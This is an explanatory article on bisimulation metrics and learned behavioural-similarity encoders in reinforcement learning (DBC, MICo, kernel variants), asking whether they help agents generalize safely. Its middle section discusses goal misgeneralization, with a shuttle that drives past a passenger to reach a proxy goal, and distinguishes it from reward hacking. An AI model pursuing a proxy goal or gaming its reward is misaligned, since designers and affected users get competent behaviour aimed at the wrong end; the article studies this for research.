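# Do learned behavioural-similarity representations make agents generalize more safely?

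## What is behavioural similarity, and what would safer generalization mean?

In reinforcement learning, two situations are behaviourally similar when they offer similar rewards and lead to similar situations, even if they look different. A cleaning robot that enters the same kitchen at noon and at dusk receives very different camera images, but the same movements take it to the same places and earn it the same reward. Several methods train neural networks to give behaviourally similar situations similar internal representations. The hope is that an agent using these representations will cope better when its surroundings change, since a change in lighting cannot mislead an agent whose representations leave lighting out. How far that hope holds depends on what changes and on what counts as coping.

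### Agents, rewards and encoders

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the *agent*, by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. Everything the agent acts on is the *environment*. At each step the environment is in some *state*, a complete description of the environment at that moment. The agent receives an *observation* of that state, such as a camera image, and chooses an action. It then receives a number, the *reward*, and the environment moves to its next state. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time.

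Rewards that come later usually count for less. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. The agent's return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where r₀ is the reward at the current step. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of γ = 0.99 and a single reward of 1 at the end of the task. An agent that finishes in 15 steps has a return of 0.86 and one that takes 17 steps has a return of 0.84, so the discount favours the quicker route. The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from there onwards.

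An observation may not reveal the state. In another of Murphy's examples, a picture of a door could match many places in a building, each of which calls for a different action. Much of the theory assumes that the observation does reveal the state, and that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action. Such an environment is called a *Markov decision process*, or MDP.

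A camera image consists of thousands of numbers, many of them irrelevant to the task, so the agent first passes it through an *encoder*, a network that turns the image into a short vector. The policy's only input is this vector, called the *representation*, so it cannot use information the encoder drops. It may come to rely on any information that remains.

### Five rooms and two colours of paint

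For example, a robot might move through a grid of five rooms with two actions, "left" and "right". It receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends in the charging room and nothing elsewhere.

| State | Reward per step | "Right" leads to | "Left" leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red room | 0 | Hall | Red room |
| Blue room | 0 | Hall | Blue room |
| Hall | 0 | Charging room | Red or blue room, at even odds |
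| Charging room | 1 | Charging room | Charging room |
| Locked room (red walls) | 0 | Locked room | Locked room |

The red room and the blue room differ only in their paint. The locked room is also red and differs from the red room only by a bolt across the door, which covers a few pixels. The red room therefore looks almost identical to the locked room and much less like the blue room.

Bisimulation is the exact, yes-or-no form of behavioural similarity, and it groups the rooms differently. Two states s and t are bisimilar if two conditions hold for every action a:

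- the reward is the same, R(s, a) = R(t, a);
- the chance of landing in each group G of bisimilar states is the same, P(G | s, a) = P(G | t, a).

This definition looks circular because its second condition refers to the groups it is supposed to produce. Taking the coarsest grouping that satisfies both conditions resolves this. *Equivalence Notions and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Givan, Dean and Greig, 2003) finds that grouping by repeated splitting. In the example, all five rooms start in one group. The charging room splits off first because it gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. The hall splits off next because it is the only remaining room that reaches the charging room in one step. The locked room then splits off from the red and blue rooms because they lead to the hall and it does not.

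The splitting stops there. "Left" keeps the robot in the red or blue room where it started, but both rooms belong to the same group, so the second condition holds. With γ = 0.9, the best achievable values are 10 for the charging room, 9 for the hall, 8.1 for both the red and the blue room, and 0 for the locked room. Givan and colleagues proved that an optimal policy for the merged version, which has four states instead of five, yields an optimal policy for the original. An encoder that copied this grouping would give the red and blue rooms the same code and discard their colour.

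### From a relation to a distance

Behavioural similarity comes from concurrency theory, the branch of computer science that studies processes running side by side, including when an outside observer could tell two of them apart. Larsen and Skou (1989), in *Bisimulation Through Probabilistic Testing (Preliminary Report)*, extended earlier work by David Park and Robin Milner to processes that involve chance. Deng and Feng (2017), in *Probabilistic bisimilarity as testing equivalence*, credit Larsen and Skou with starting the study of this probabilistic version of the idea and with describing it through the tests an observer could run.

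Planning researchers borrowed bisimulation to solve large MDPs faster, by replacing them with smaller ones that have the same solution. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, adapted algorithms for shrinking automata. Their later paper with Greig developed bisimulation as the notion of equivalence and noted that the merged MDP may have exponentially fewer states. This work did not address how an agent would perform in an environment other than the one it was built for.

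The exact relation is brittle. If the red room's door jams once in a thousand tries and the blue room's door twice, the two rooms are no longer bisimilar, and the relation treats them as no more alike than the red room and the locked one. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012; first published in 2004), point out that such probabilities usually come from experiments or rough estimates, so a small error can separate states that belong together. In their four-state example, one state pays a reward and two others reach it with slightly different probabilities. The relation separates those two states however small the reward and the difference in probabilities are, but if the reward is exactly zero, it groups all four states together.

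One fix is to allow small differences. *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (Dean, Givan and Leach, 2013; originally 1997) lets states share a group when their rewards and transition probabilities differ by no more than a small ε. But closeness within a tolerance is not transitive. In one of the paper's examples, with ε = 0.01, one set of states can merge with either of two others, although those two differ too much to merge with each other. The better merge may depend on later splits, and the algorithm just picks one.

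Ferns and colleagues replaced the grouping with a distance, the *bisimulation metric*. For each action, it adds the difference in immediate reward to the discounted difference between next-state distributions, then takes the largest total over actions. The distance is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar. They also required it to vary smoothly with rewards and probabilities, because otherwise a distance of 0 for bisimilar pairs and 1 for all others would qualify, and that would be no more discriminating than the old relation. Under the new metric, the two jamming doors separate the red and blue rooms by only a tiny distance. The distance also limits how much the optimal values of two states can differ, so merging nearby states introduces little error. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) extended the construction to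 continuous states, which any task involving a moving robot needs.

The change from yes-or-no groups to distances matters a good deal for neural networks, because an encoder outputs vectors, which have distances between them. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* that yes-or-no groups don't measure how different two states are, and that a continuous representation would need infinitely many groups.

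In *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026) interpret these distances as a game, which may be the most intuitive way to understand them. A challenger picks an action at one of two states to try to expose a difference in reward, now or later. A matcher responds from the other state and tries to hide the difference. The distance is the total difference the challenger can force. They introduced the game because nearly every such metric in practical use depends on a discount factor below 1, but many tasks, such as reaching a destination, have no natural discount.

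### Distractors, cues and proxy goals

These definitions all refer to one fixed MDP. Generalization concerns how the agent behaves in environments that differ from the one it trained in. A driving agent can face at least three such differences, which should be tested separately.

The mildest change is to a *distractor*, a part of the observation that varies independently of the task and its reward. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) argue in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* that a driving agent's representation should keep the direction of the road and the positions of other cars, but be insensitive to clouds and to the make of the cars. Luo and colleagues formalize the condition by splitting the hidden state into a task-relevant part s and a noise part ξ. The next s depends only on the present s and the action, the next ξ depends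 only on the present ξ, and ξ has no effect on reward. Two observations that differ only in their noise are then bisimilar, and Luo and colleagues prove that the exact bisimulation metric puts them at distance zero. If behavioural similarity helps agents generalize across any kind of change, it should help with this one.

*Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes a harder case, in which a car trains where traffic is heavy by day and sparse at night. The traffic depends on people's daily routines rather than on brightness. But the car can do well in training by slowing down whenever it is bright, a rule that fails when a special event fills the roads after dark. Brightness here is a *reward-correlated cue*, a feature that accompanies reward in training without causing it. Ding and colleagues add that methods which protect an agent against small random disturbances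 do not cover this case, because the change is large and structured.

Breaking the pairing between task and cue tests for it. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a study of robots that follow verbal instructions, uses training data in which task A always comes with visual cue A and task B with cue B. Its test swaps the cues and counts how often the robot attempts the task that matches the cue instead of the one in the instruction. The strength of the pairing also matters. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning chose tools based on superficial cues in the prompt, and this habit largely disappeared once the correlation between cue and task fell below about 80%. That figure comes from a very different kind of agent, so it is at most a hint of how strong a pairing must be to do harm.

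In the five-room example, an encoder can pass the cloud test and still fail the daylight test. Suppose that in the training building every open room is red and every locked room is blue. The bisimulation metric correctly puts them far apart, because open rooms lead to the charger and locked rooms lead nowhere. An encoder can reproduce that distance by recording only the paint colour and ignoring whether the door is locked. Correct distances on the training states therefore don't establish which feature the encoder uses, and if someone repaints the building, a robot relying on colour will walk into locked doors. Paint that correlates with the locks doesn't meet the independence condition for noise, so the zero-distance result does not apply to it.

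Now suppose the car is a shuttle that earns reward for picking up passengers, and that in training the passengers always wait at the last stop. In a new town, someone waits halfway along the route. The shuttle drives past them to the last stop, smoothly and within the speed limit. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one it was trained for. In their best-known demonstration, a video-game agent runs to the end of the level and ignores the coin it was meant to collect. *Capability generalization* means staying competent in a new situation, whichever goal the agent pursues. A shuttle that stalled at the first unfamiliar junction would lack it. Reaching the last stop is a *proxy goal*. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts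 and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define a proxy goal as a reward function that calls for much the same behaviour as the true goal in most training situations but radically different behaviour in some new ones.

Langosco and colleagues formally define goal misgeneralization as occurring when an agent gets low reward in a new environment and its behaviour fits a model of something pursuing a goal better than a model of an unoptimized policy. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they never specify what counts as low, which leaves borderline cases open to judgement. The same paper separates goal misgeneralization from reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a reward that poorly matched what the designers wanted. The shuttle example is not reward hacking, because its reward was correct throughout.

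A shuttle whose encoder ignores the weather will still drive past the stranded passenger, in heavy rain as reliably as in sunshine. Ignoring the weather may also make matters worse, because Langosco and colleagues list robust capability as one of two preconditions for goal misgeneralization. The other is a proxy that diverges from the intended goal. They consider goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous than a failure of capability, since an incompetent agent risks accidents while a competent one can steer toward arbitrarily bad states. For this reason, Abdel Sadek and colleagues count generalization as safe only if the agent both acts capably in new situations and uses its capabilities for the intended goal.

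Even if an encoder resists misleading cues, the agent may still have the wrong goal. The encoder might represent the passenger and the last stop separately and accurately, and the policy could still head for the stop. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training situations give no signal against pursuing a proxy goal when every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. A behavioural distance adds no information in that case, because it is built from rewards and transitions. If passengers wait at the last stop on every training route, "pick up the passenger" and "reach the last stop" give rewards at the same moments and produce the same distances.

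A few counterexamples in training may not be enough either. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that some policy that pursues the proxy everywhere will still count as approximately optimal if the share of training situations that separate the two goals is no larger than the margin by which training may fall short of the optimum. The theorem does not establish how often training finds such a policy. Their proposed remedy changes which situations are used in training and leaves the encoder unchanged.

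The goal test also requires a record of where the shuttle went. Most experiments on distractors report the agent's total reward, which can be zero whether the shuttle stalls or goes past its passenger.

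## How does deep bisimulation for control train an encoder?

Zhang and colleagues introduced deep bisimulation for control (DBC) to make the bisimulation metric usable with camera images. DBC trains an encoder so that the distance between two of its output vectors, called latent states, approximates the bisimulation distance between the situations they represent. Computing the exact metric requires a complete list of states and their transition probabilities. An agent that learns from images has neither, so DBC estimates the distances from experience, and these estimates cause most of its training failures.

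### The metric as an equation

The bisimulation metric d is the solution of

d(s, t) = maxₐ [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ W(d)(P(s, a), P(t, a)) ]

Here P(s, a) is the distribution over next states after action a in state s. W(d) is the *Wasserstein distance*, which turns distances between states into a distance between two distributions. This version of the equation appears in *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023). The 2004 original weights the reward term and the next-state term separately.

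Because d appears on both sides, the equation defines it as a fixed point, meaning that applying the right-hand side to the correct d returns the same d. Ferns and colleagues proved that exactly one distance function has this property, even with infinitely many states. One can find it by starting with a distance of zero between all states and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Each pass reduces the largest remaining error to at most γ times its previous size.

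In the five-room example, with γ = 0.9, the first pass puts the charging room at distance 1 from every other room and leaves all other distances at 0. The second pass puts the hall 0.9 away from the locked room, because "right" leads from the hall to the charging room. The third pass puts the red room 0.81 away from the locked room. Later passes add rewards from further ahead, and the distance between the red room and the locked room settles at 8.1. After 44 passes, every distance is within 0.1 of its final value.

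Ferns and colleagues explain the Wasserstein distance as a shipping problem, in which one distribution is a set of supplies and the other a set of demands. Each shipment moves some probability from a state x to a state y, and counts as the amount moved multiplied by d(x, y). The Wasserstein distance is the smallest total for any plan that meets every demand. For example, suppose "left" leads from the hall to the red or blue room with equal probability, and from the red room back to itself. Matching the two distributions means moving half the probability from blue to red. The red and blue rooms are at distance zero, so the Wasserstein distance is also zero, whereas comparing the probabilities room by room would give a difference of one half.

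The same calculation gives the distance between the red and blue rooms with the jamming doors. The doors' failure rates differ by one in a thousand, so matching the two rooms' outcomes means moving 0.001 of the probability between the hall and a side room. The hall and the side room are 9 apart under the metric, and multiplying 0.001 by 9 gives 0.009. After discounting, the red and blue rooms are about 0.008 apart.

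Computing the bisimulation metric exactly requires solving an optimal transport problem for every pair of states and every action, on every pass. Ferns, Castro and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Computing State Similarity in Markov Decision Processes*, timed this on small grid worlds. With γ = 0.9, a world of 36 states took 41 seconds, and the computation failed on worlds of 100 and 196 states. When they approximated each next-state distribution with ten samples, the 196-state world took about 40 minutes. Computers are much faster now, but no table of state pairs could cover all the images a camera might produce.

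### One training step

DBC does without the table. The agent alternates between acting and learning, and each round goes as follows.

1. The encoder turns the current observation, a short stack of video frames, into a latent state of 50 numbers. The policy chooses an action. The program saves the observation, action, reward and next observation in a *replay buffer*, which holds up to a million such records.
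2. The program draws 128 records at random and makes a shuffled copy of this batch. It pairs each record i with the record j that has landed in the same position in the copy, so most pairs join unrelated moments.
3. It updates the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm in which one network chooses actions and two others, the critics, estimate the return.
4. A *dynamics model* takes the latent state and the recorded action of each record and predicts the next latent state. The prediction is a Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution), given by a mean μ and a covariance Σ that describes its spread.
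5. The program computes a target distance for each pair and adjusts the encoder so that the actual distance between the two latent states comes closer to it.
6. It adjusts the dynamics model so that its predictions come closer to the latent states that actually followed.

Step 5 contains the bisimulation part. Writing z for a latent state and r for a recorded reward, the encoder's loss for one pair is

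J = ( ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γ W₂ )²

The first term is the L1 distance, which adds up the differences between corresponding numbers in the two vectors. W₂ is the 2-Wasserstein distance between the two predicted distributions, a variant that squares the shipping distances before averaging and takes the square root at the end. Zhang and colleagues chose it because for Gaussians it needs no search for a shipping plan:

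W₂² = ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖₂² + ‖Σᵢ^½ − Σⱼ^½‖²

The first part is the squared straight-line distance between the means. The second compares the spreads entry by entry and is zero when the covariances are equal.

Suppose one pair has latent states (1.2, 0.3) and (0.2, −0.2), shortened to two numbers each. Their L1 distance is 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5. The recorded rewards are 1 and 0.4, so they differ by 0.6. The model predicts next latent states with equal covariances and with means (0.9, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.0), which are a Euclidean distance of 0.5 apart. With γ = 0.9, the target is 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.05. The latent states are therefore 0.45 too far apart, and the loss is 0.45² = 0.2025. The update changes the encoder's weights to bring the latent states closer together. If they had been 0.6 apart, the loss would have been the same, but the update would have moved them farther apart.

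During this update, the program treats the target as a fixed number. Otherwise the encoder could lower the loss by changing the inputs to the dynamics model. The target still depends on what the encoder has already learned, because the predicted next states are latent states. Each update therefore builds on the current estimate of the distance one step later, much as each pass over the five rooms built on the one before. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) describes the updates as an approximate form of that iteration.

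The distance loss, the critics' errors (step 3) and the dynamics model's errors (step 6) all adjust the encoder. Learning from the dynamics model's errors is in effect a form of self-prediction. A DBC agent's success is therefore not necessarily due to the distance loss. The most informative comparisons replace only that loss and keep the rest of the architecture, as Zhang and colleagues did for their reconstruction and contrastive baselines.

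### How the target differs from the exact metric

The exact metric takes the worst case over actions, which is hard to compute when actions are continuous, such as the torques on a robot's joints. It can also be very pessimistic. In the five-room example, it puts the hall and the charging room 10 apart because a robot that always went left would earn 1 per step if it started in the charging room and nothing if it started in the hall. A robot that always goes right earns the same from either start after the first step, so the distance for that policy is 1, which is also the difference between the two rooms' optimal values.

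DBC therefore aims at an on-policy metric, a form that Pablo Samuel Castro had proposed in 2020 for judging a fixed policy:

d_π(s, t) = |r_π(s) − r_π(t)| + γ W(d_π)(P_π(s), P_π(t))

Here r_π and P_π are the reward and the next-state distribution, averaged over the actions that policy π takes. In DBC the policy keeps changing, so the encoder's training target changes too.

The actual loss also differs from this on-policy form because it uses the one action stored in each record, which an older version of the policy may have chosen. Suppose the cleaning robot drove forward in the kitchen at noon and turned round in the same spot at dusk. The model predicts different next states for the two records, so the target is positive, although the two situations are behaviourally identical. If such pairs are common, the encoder can lower its loss by representing noon and dusk differently, which keeps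 some information about the lighting in the representation. The problem should fade as the policy settles on one action per situation, but it means that the exact metric's invariance to distractors only partly carries over to DBC.

The dynamics model also introduces errors. If a corridor leads at random to one of two very different rooms, a single Gaussian has to centre its prediction somewhere between them, and that point may not correspond to any real room. DBC measures distance inconsistently, using L1 distance between present latent states and straight-line distance between predicted ones. In the worked example, L1 would have put the predicted means 0.7 apart instead of 0.5 and raised the target from 1.05 to 1.23. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong point out that earlier proofs that a unique metric exists don't cover this mismatch, the 2-Wasserstein distance or the learned model.

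DBC's released code differs from its paper. The loss above uses plain distances, but according to Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, the code computes the differences in reward and predicted state with a Huber loss, which is quadratic for small differences and linear for large ones. The code also ends the image encoder with layer normalization, which rescales each latent state, whereas Zhang and colleagues' appendix describes a tanh function, which would confine each of the state's 50 numbers to between −1 and 1.

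### Collapse and explosion

Many tasks have *sparse* rewards, meaning that nearly every step earns the same amount, usually nothing. Suppose the robot in the five rooms has only gone left so far. It has earned nothing from the red room, the hall or the locked room, so the on-policy distance between any two of them is zero. The exact metric would put the red room and the locked room 8.1 apart, because it includes what the robot would earn by going right. An encoder that gives all these rooms the same latent state has a distance loss of zero. The policy then gets the same input in all of them and cannot distinguish an open room from a locked one. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong call this *embedding collapse*.

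On-policy distances between states provably can't exceed the largest difference in reward under the current policy, divided by 1 − γ. If the policy never finds a reward, this limit is zero, whatever the environment is like, and training pushes the encoder to collapse by giving every state the same representation. Collapse also undermines a convergence proof by Zhang and colleagues. The proof assumes that the policy keeps improving throughout training, but a policy can't improve when the encoder gives it no usable information.

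Latent distances can also grow without limit, which Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong call *embedding explosion*. Suppose γ = 0.99 and two records have equal rewards. If the dynamics model predicts next latent states that are 2% further apart than the current ones, the target is 0.99 × 1.02, or about 1.01 times the current distance. The encoder moves the latent states apart to match the target, the model learns to predict the more distant states, and the next target is larger again. Under the exact metric, with rewards between 0 and 1, no distance can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 here.

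Their first remedy puts that limit into the network. Whenever the encoder or the dynamics model produces a vector longer than half the largest possible distance, the program shortens it to that length. This stops explosion but does nothing about missing rewards, so they add two further training signals:

- A curiosity bonus rewards the agent for reaching situations that its dynamics model predicted badly. This encourages exploration and gives the distance loss some reward differences to work with. While the bonus lasts, the encoder separates situations by their novelty as well as by the task.
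- An *inverse dynamics* model has to work out from two successive latent states which action the agent took. An encoder that has collapsed cannot support this, so the loss keeps information about whatever the agent can control. Clouds and other things beyond the agent's influence don't help with the prediction.

The result is no longer a pure behavioural-similarity representation. For example, inverse dynamics can preserve the position of a door that the agent can open, even if the door does not affect reward.

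Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong tested the remedies on simulated control tasks. In the first, a cart balances a pole and earns reward only while the pole is within 0.12 degrees of upright, instead of the usual 12. In some runs, they also appended random numbers to the observation as distractors. Even without distractors, DBC's latent states exploded and it failed to learn the task, although plain SAC solved it. Adding only the length limit let DBC match SAC. With enough distractors, SAC failed too, but the agent with both the length limit and the curiosity bonus succeeded.

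In the second task, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and it gets a large reward only at the top. Every agent without the curiosity bonus failed, including plain SAC. The task is therefore poor evidence of collapse, since an agent that never reaches the top learns nothing with any encoder. With the bonus but no length limit, DBC was unstable and also failed. Adding the limit solved the task, and adding inverse dynamics made learning faster and steadier. On a third task, swinging up a pendulum for sparse rewards, ordinary DBC did about as well as the improved version, so sparse rewards don't always make DBC fail.

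A test with camera images better isolates the harm from the distance loss. The agent had to swing up a pole on a cart for sparse rewards, and some runs had natural video playing in the background. DBC struggled without the video and made no progress with it. SAC learned in both conditions, though it started later with the video. Since DBC here is SAC with extra losses, those losses seem to have made learning harder. The improved version did much better than DBC in both conditions, over five random seeds (repeated runs from different starting points).

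A much simpler change also helped. DBC gives the reward difference a weight of 1 and the next-state distance a weight of γ = 0.99. On the sparse pole-balancing task, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong set both weights to 0.5, which lowers the largest possible distance from 100 to 1, and training became far more stable. But the distance then reflects much less of the difference in later rewards. A reward difference ten steps ahead keeps about 90% of its weight at 0.99 and only 0.1% at 0.5. Their bound on the resulting value error is then at least 196 on a scale that runs from 0 to 100, so it guarantees nothing. The agent still did well, perhaps because the critics, which still use the long horizon, also train the encoder.

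### Learning from a fixed dataset

All these agents could collect more experience. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent has to learn from a fixed log of someone else's behaviour, as when engineers train a driving policy from recorded trips. Researchers usually train the encoder first, freeze it, and then train the policy on its output. Earlier studies had found that behavioural-similarity encoders did significantly worse in this setting than other kinds. *Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-based Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zang, Li and colleagues, 2023) investigates why, using MICo and SimSR, two relatives of DBC that build their targets from the same kind of recursion.

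Missing transitions are one cause of error in the learned distances. Suppose a log contains two transitions, both with reward 0, but none from the states they lead to. The loss only requires the distance between the two starting states to equal γ times the distance between the two next states. With γ = 0.9, an encoder that places the starting states 0.9 apart and the next states 1 apart has zero loss, even though the true distances are zero if no reward ever follows. An agent that could keep exploring would probably visit the later states and correct the error. In offline training, the error stays in the frozen encoder that the policy uses.

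Zang and colleagues also measured the gap. They trained an agent to convergence, recorded 10,000 steps of its behaviour and fitted distances to samples of 100 to 2,000 steps. The average squared violation of the recursion was at most 0.0032, but the average squared error against the distances they treated as true was between 0.279 and 0.292, and larger samples did not reduce it. Some of that error may be an artefact, because they used the difference between two states' values as the true distance. That difference equals the true distance only if one state's reward is at least as high as the other's at every later step. If each state has the higher reward at different steps, the reward differences cancel in the values but add up in the metric.

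To compensate for missing transitions, they use an *expectile* loss, which weights errors by their direction. The squared error gets weight τ if the target is larger than the current distance, and 1 − τ if it is smaller. With τ = 0.6, the pair in the worked example, whose distance was 0.45 too large, would contribute 0.4 × 0.2025 = 0.081 to the loss, while a distance 0.45 too small would contribute 0.6 × 0.2025 = 0.1215. Zang and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, as τ approaches 1, the distances approach a worst case over the actions in the log. This restores part of the worst-case comparison that on-policy metrics leave out.

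They argue that the expectile loss implicitly avoids the missing-transition problem. But it doesn't fix their own counterexample, because the two-record encoder has zero error on the logged data and reweighting can't change that. The theorem also describes a limit far from the values of τ that work in practice. In their tests, performance rose until τ = 0.6 and fell sharply at 0.7. The support for the expectile loss is therefore mainly empirical.

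The scale of the rewards is a separate problem. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, targets can reach 100. SimSR uses a cosine distance, which Zang and colleagues treat as having a maximum of 1, so the encoder can't match the larger targets. In one of their runs without rescaling, the targets stayed above the actual distances throughout training, and the latent states came to vary in far fewer independent directions. To fix this, they rescale rewards to between 0 and 1 and multiply the reward difference by 1 − γ, so that the largest target is 1. They advise against shrinking the reward term further, since that weakens the link between latent distance and value.

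Whether this fix works depends on the distance used. MICo's distance has no upper limit, and the same rescaling badly hurt its performance. DBC's L1 loss has no built-in limit either, so SimSR's recipe does not transfer to it directly.

Zang and colleagues tested both changes on 12 standard datasets of simulated walking and running, with ten seeds each. The observations were joint positions and speeds, not images. Without reward scaling, SimSR failed on almost every dataset. Scaling the rewards brought it roughly level with the same policy-learning method without a pretrained encoder, and the expectile loss improved the results further.

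They then used eight datasets of camera images and three seeds. The two changes raised SimSR's summed score from 3,507 to about 4,100 (the paper prints a total of 4,043, which does not match its eight individual scores). The expectile loss alone raised MICo's from 2,715 to about 3,250. CURL, a contrastive method, scored 3,426, slightly below unmodified SimSR but above even the improved MICo. SimSR also did not lead on every dataset. On expert recordings of a walking robot, it scored 580, while an encoder trained by inverse dynamics scored 850.

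## How do MICo and later metrics differ from DBC?

DBC needs a dynamics model with Gaussian predictions because the Wasserstein distance between next-state distributions otherwise takes too much computation. *MICo* (Castro, Kastner and colleagues, 2021), short for "matching under independent couplings", dropped the Wasserstein distance. It draws a next state independently for each of the two situations and compares the draws. Later methods mostly changed how they measure distance between the encoder's vectors, and one line of work changed what counts as similar behaviour.

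### Two robots with independent luck

For a policy π, the MICo distance U is the solution of

U(s, t) = |r_π(s) − r_π(t)| + γ E[U(s′, t′)]

Here s′ and t′ are next states drawn independently from P_π(s) and P_π(t), and E is the average over all draws. The reward term is the same as in the on-policy metric that DBC is meant to approximate. MICo averages the distance over every possible pair of next states, instead of using the matching that minimizes the average distance, as the Wasserstein distance does.

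Suppose two robots start in states s and t and follow the same policy, with independent random transitions. U(s, t) is the average discounted sum of the absolute differences between their expected rewards at each step. Castro and colleagues formalize this as an MDP whose states are pairs of states, which makes U an ordinary value function. Standard algorithms for learning values from experience can therefore learn U, and they converge to the exact distance if rewards depend only on the state and the algorithm keeps updating every pair. Sampled estimates of the Wasserstein version, by contrast, are generally biased.

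Computing MICo exactly also takes fewer operations. With N states and A actions, one pass of the exact bisimulation metric solves N²A transport problems, each taking about N³ operations in practice. One pass of MICo computes N² averages over at most N² pairs each. The total falls from about N⁵A to N⁴, a 784-fold reduction for a grid world with 196 states and four actions, ignoring constants. A factor of four in that reduction comes from following a single policy, so any on-policy metric would have it too.

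A drawback of MICo is that a state can be at a positive distance from itself. Suppose a state leads with equal probability to A or B, which are at distance 1 from each other and 0 from themselves. Two robots that start there and move independently end up in different states half the time, so the average next-state distance is 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the self-distance is 0.45. The Wasserstein distance would be zero, because it matches A with A and B with B.

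Castro and colleagues write that a state's self-distance is zero exactly when everything that follows it under the policy is deterministic, but it is also zero when the randomness never affects reward. In the five-room example, a robot that always goes left moves from the hall to the red or blue room at random, but it earns nothing in either, so the hall's self-distance is zero.

Self-distances complicate the treatment of distractors. Luo and colleagues point out that MICo generally assigns a nonzero distance to two observations that differ only in noise, unless the policy and the transitions are deterministic. Suppose the kitchen looks different at noon and at dusk but leads to the same random outcomes. The distance between the two images then equals the distance from either image to itself, which could be 0.45. Subtracting the self-distance would reduce it to zero.

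### Lengths and angles

The usual distances between vectors are zero for identical vectors, so they cannot represent a self-distance. Castro and colleagues use a formula that can:

U(x, y) ≈ ( ‖φ(x)‖² + ‖φ(y)‖² ) / 2 + β θ

φ(x) is the encoder's output for x, θ is the angle between the two outputs, and β is 0.1 in their main experiments. When x and y are the same, the angle is zero and only the squared length remains. A self-distance of 0.45 therefore corresponds to a vector of length 0.67. The angle represents what is left after subtracting the self-distances, which they call the *reduced MICo distance*:

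ΠU(x, y) = U(x, y) − ½ U(x, x) − ½ U(y, y)

If the policy treats the noon and dusk kitchens alike, their self-distances are equal and their reduced distance is zero. An encoder that fitted the formula perfectly would give them vectors of the same length and direction, so the representation would not encode the lighting after all.

However, a perfect fit is often impossible. An angle cannot exceed π radians, so with β = 0.1 the angle term is at most about 0.31. The encoder can represent a larger reduced distance only by making the vectors longer, which makes both states' self-distances too large.

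To train the encoder, the program draws two recorded transitions and moves U(x, y) towards |r_x − r_y| + γ U(x′, y′). It computes the target with an older copy of the encoder, which it refreshes every 8,000 steps in the Atari experiments. The method needs no dynamics model and adds no parameters to the agent.

Castro and colleagues added the MICo loss to five Atari-playing agents (DQN, Rainbow, QR-DQN, IQN and Munchausen-IQN). They trained each agent on 60 games with five seeds per game, for a total of 1,500 runs with MICo. MICo improved all five agents on the main measure, the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the runs' scores relative to human play. The loss needed tuning. Using six games, they set its weight to 0.01 for DQN and Rainbow and 0.5 for the others. The agents were trained and tested on the same games, so the gains show better learning but are little evidence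 about generalization.

They also tested 12 simulated control tasks with camera images, and SAC with the MICo loss did best. When they replaced DBC's distance loss with MICo's and kept its dynamics and reward models, its performance improved to match plain SAC. DBC's distance loss had therefore made the agent worse than SAC, consistent with the pole-balancing results of Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong. However, all the agents used settings based on a standard SAC implementation, and some of these differ from the settings in DBC's released code.

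### What the reduced distance guarantees

The full MICo distance U is an upper bound on the difference in value between two states, so |V_π(s) − V_π(t)| ≤ U(s, t). The reduced distance, which determines the angles between codes, does not bound this difference. In a counterexample by Castro and colleagues, state x gives a reward of 1 and then leads with equal probability back to x or to y, where the agent stays and receives no reward. With γ = 0.9, the values differ by 1.82 but the reduced distance is only 1.29. When outcomes are random, an encoder that follows the reduced distance may therefore place states with quite different values too close together. In randomly generated MDPs, however, the reduced distance exceeded the difference in value on average, and by less than either U or the on-policy bisimulation metric did.

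The same four researchers returned to the problem in *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes*. They start from a measure of similarity, called a kernel, instead of a distance:

k(x, y) = 1 − ½ |r_π(x) − r_π(y)| + γ E[k(x′, y′)]

This version assumes rewards between −1 and 1. A kernel of this type works like a dot product between vectors, so it defines a squared distance, k(x, x) + k(y, y) − 2k(x, y). They prove that this squared distance equals the reduced MICo distance. The reduced distance is therefore never negative, and states can be represented as points in Euclidean space whose squared straight-line distances equal it.

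Some distances can't be reproduced as squared straight-line distances between points. Suppose states A, B and C are 2 apart from one another, and states D and E are each 1 away from A, B and C and 2 away from each other. If the points match every distance except the one between D and E, the squared distance between D and E can be at most 4/3, which is less than the required 2.

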